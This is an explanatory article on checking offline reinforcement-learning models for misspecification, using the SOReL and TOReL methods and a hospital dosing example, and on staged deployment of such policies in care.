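The models' average squared error equals their average squared distance from the ensemble's mean prediction plus the squared distance of that mean from the truth. The cross term averages to zero because the mean is taken over the same ensemble. Fellows and colleagues estimate both parts on a held-out tenth of the log.

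The table gives the expected values for the ward's single-dose models at doses of 0, 1 and 2 units, using exact posteriors with flat priors.

| Model class | Records | Squared-error term | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 300 | 0.114 | 0.0033 |
| Straight line | 30,000 | 0.111 | 0.00003 |
| Quadratic | 300 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Quadratic | 30,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

For the quadratic, the squared-error and variance terms are equal and shrink together. For the straight line, the squared-error term starts at 34 times the variance term and hardly falls as records accumulate. Fellows and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning that the posterior is confident but biased. Ensemble disagreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

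### SOReL and TOReL

Fellows and colleagues build two algorithms on this measure. SOReL learns a policy, and chooses its settings in two stages:

1. It chooses the settings of the dynamics model and the ensemble that minimise the posterior information loss, while keeping the two terms roughly equal.
2. It trains policies with different planner settings inside the resulting models, and keeps the settings with the highest predicted return.

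The predicted return is the median over many simulated runs, and the spread of the runs indicates how uncertain it is. TOReL uses the same stages to tune other offline algorithms, which only requires the predicted return to rank the settings correctly.

On the half-cheetah, SOReL's predicted returns were off by an average of 120, compared with 470 for fitted Q-evaluation. On the hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. The half-cheetah figures exclude small logs, where the two terms did not match well enough to count as calibrated. Excluding them is reasonable because the method flags such cases in advance, but the average error of 120 therefore does not apply to small logs. On the hopper, the terms matched, but the simulated returns remained widely spread, which was itself a warning.

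Fellows and colleagues ran these tests on their deliberately varied logs. A hospital's charts are likely to be less varied, because its doctors follow similar guidelines. The comparison also required erasing the policy's memory at every step, because fitted Q-evaluation handles only policies that depend on the current state.

TOReL's predicted returns had a strong, positive and statistically significant correlation with actual returns across many settings in 18 of the 28 combinations of algorithm and data set tested.

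| Algorithm | Combinations | Strong, significant positive correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 8 | 2 | 0.00 |
| ReBRAC | 8 | 7 | 0.30 |
| *MOPO* | 6 | 4 | −0.68 |
| MOReL | 6 | 5 | −0.53 |

On ten combinations where they could also test standard off-policy evaluation, TOReL had a strong, significant correlation on six and fitted Q-evaluation on four. The correlation of −0.53 for MOReL, on a walker data set, was also significant. On that data set, settings with higher predicted returns tended to do worse in reality, and a developer with only the log would not have known. (The −0.68 for *MOPO* came from only six settings and could be chance.)

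These experiments varied the log, the algorithm and the planner's settings. None used a model class that was deliberately too small, so although they show that the predictions are often useful, they do not directly test whether the measure detects misspecification.

### How the warning can fail

The squared-error term in the ward's table uses the true average benefits, which nobody knows. Fellows and colleagues instead use the error on recorded outcomes, which include chance variation. On the ward, this variation adds 0.5 to the term for every model. Even the correct quadratic would have a term of about 0.505 instead of 0.005, and it would hardly improve with more data, which would be a false warning of misspecification. The problem is small for simulated robots because they move almost deterministically, but a hospital would have to estimate the chance variation and subtract it.

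In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the measure to several agents acting together. They note that the unknown amount of chance variation is constant, so a developer can measure changes in the loss but not its level. Their method keeps adding data until the loss on a fixed set of held-out records stops changing. For the ward's straight line, the loss is 0.118 with 300 records, 0.112 with 3,000 and 0.111 with 30,000. Their rule would accept this as convergence, but Fellows and colleagues regard an error that stops shrinking as a warning. In the walker experiment by Xiong, Liu and colleagues, changes in the loss and the true regret both levelled off at roughly 500,000 records. The plateau therefore showed when more data stopped helping, but not how good the model was.

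A more serious problem is that the regret bound of Fellows and colleagues weights errors by the situations that the new policy would meet, while the held-out charts come from the doctors' decisions. At 4 units, the straight line's squared-error term is about 35, which is more than 300 times its value on the log. The straight line's misspecification is still detectable in the log, but that of a cubic model with a narrow, wrong prior is not. Suppose the ward has 30,000 records and the model's prior for c has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At the logged doses, both terms are 0.00005, as they are for the quadratic. At 4 units, the model predicts a benefit of 4.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the program recommends that dose, which has no benefit.

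Fellows and colleagues expect poor coverage to show up as disagreement within the ensemble. A wide prior for c would allow this, but the narrow prior here suppresses the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues define the loss on the situations in the log and multiply it by a coverage constant in their regret bound. That constant is infinite for a dose missing from the log, so the bound provides no guarantee for that dose.

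A large squared-error term can have several causes. If the ward trains an ensemble of quadratics that all converge to the same curve, the variance term is nearly zero and the squared-error term exceeds it, as happens with the straight line. The remedy is a more varied ensemble for the quadratics and a larger model class for the straight line. The developer can often tell these two cases apart by refitting the model to increasing portions of the log. The quadratics' error shrinks towards zero, but the straight line's error levels off at 0.111. Incomplete training or a very strong prior can also keep the error high, so the developer should check whether a larger class or longer training reduces it.

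Tuning the two terms to match can hide misspecification without fixing it. Suppose every candidate model is a straight line, fitted to 300 records. The developer can make the terms equal by widening the posterior until its standard deviations are about six times as large. The model then looks calibrated on the log, but it still predicts a benefit of 8.33 for a dose of 4 units, and the recommended dose does not change. The standard deviation of that prediction is about 1.3, so the true value of 0 is more than six standard deviations away. If the candidates included a quadratic, minimising the total loss would favour it, because its loss is 0.01 and the widened line's is about 0.23. A developer should therefore record both terms before tuning and include some much richer models among the candidates.

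### Errors that no test of the log can find

If doctors give only 0, 1 or 2 units, the charts are equally probable whether c is 0.5, which would make 4 units an excellent dose, or 0, which would make it worthless. Any test of the charts that rejects the model with c = 0.5 in 5% of cases where it is correct will therefore also reject it in only 5% of cases where c is 0. The same argument applies to a hidden variable whenever the recorded data are equally probable under two different explanations.

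Knowledge from outside the log can still expose some faults without risk to patients. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) altered patients' measurements and checked how two sepsis policies responded. As lactate rose, one policy lowered the vasopressor dose, contrary to treatment guidelines. The other, which had several added safeguards, responded consistently. Ren and Liao warn that policies can copy harmful patterns from the records, such as withdrawing treatment when patients move to comfort care, and that squared error and fitted Q-evaluation cannot detect this. Their audit covers only responses on which the guidelines are clear, and it does not show which part of the model is wrong.

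### Staged deployment

A hospital can introduce a policy in stages, so that few patients are at risk while staff collect evidence that the charts cannot provide. In the first stage, often called silent or shadow mode, the policy makes recommendations that doctors do not see. It has to work with measurements as they arrive, which can expose look-ahead bias and faulty data feeds. Staff can also see how often the policy would depart from current practice. They cannot learn how patients would respond to an unusual dose it recommends, because the recommendations are not carried out.

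In the next stage, doctors see the recommendations and may reject them. This tests how doctors use the advice, which old charts cannot show. In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians six written cases with AI information in three different designs. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice but did not change significantly in quality. They improved on poor advice more easily when the program presented it directly with fewer options. A hospital therefore cannot assume that doctors will catch every bad recommendation.

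Staff can compare the forecast with the result only when patients receive the recommended treatment. If one patient received 4 units, the benefit would be around 0 instead of the predicted 8.33, a gap of about eight standard deviations. The Bayesian program restricted to straight lines stopped recommending the dose only after about 71 such failures. Staff should therefore compare forecasts with outcomes directly rather than rely on the program to detect its own error.

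Most errors are harder to see. In the two-drug example, the program predicts 85% survival for a policy under which only 65% of patients survive. Suppose the ward will stop using the policy if at least 9 of the first 30 patients die. If the forecast is right, the ward has about a 3% chance of stopping by mistake. If survival is 65%, it has about a 78% chance of stopping, but on average about three more of those 30 patients would die than under the doctors' usual choices. To learn whether a policy is better than usual care, the ward would also have to randomly assign patients to each.

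Programs can make similar comparisons automatically. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) studies methods that choose among several learning agents while the agents are in use, and how those methods characterise misspecified agents. Online selectors can use the rewards each agent earns, whereas offline selectors have to estimate them.

Staged deployment is poor at detecting rare or delayed harm. If none of 30 patients has a fatal reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the ward would need about 3,000 patients with no fatal reactions. If the outcome is disability after three months, the hospital has to wait that long before enlarging the trial to avoid treating more patients before the first results arrive. Success with one group is also weak evidence of safety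 in another, so if the hospital extends the policy to sicker patients, it needs to start again with a small number of them.
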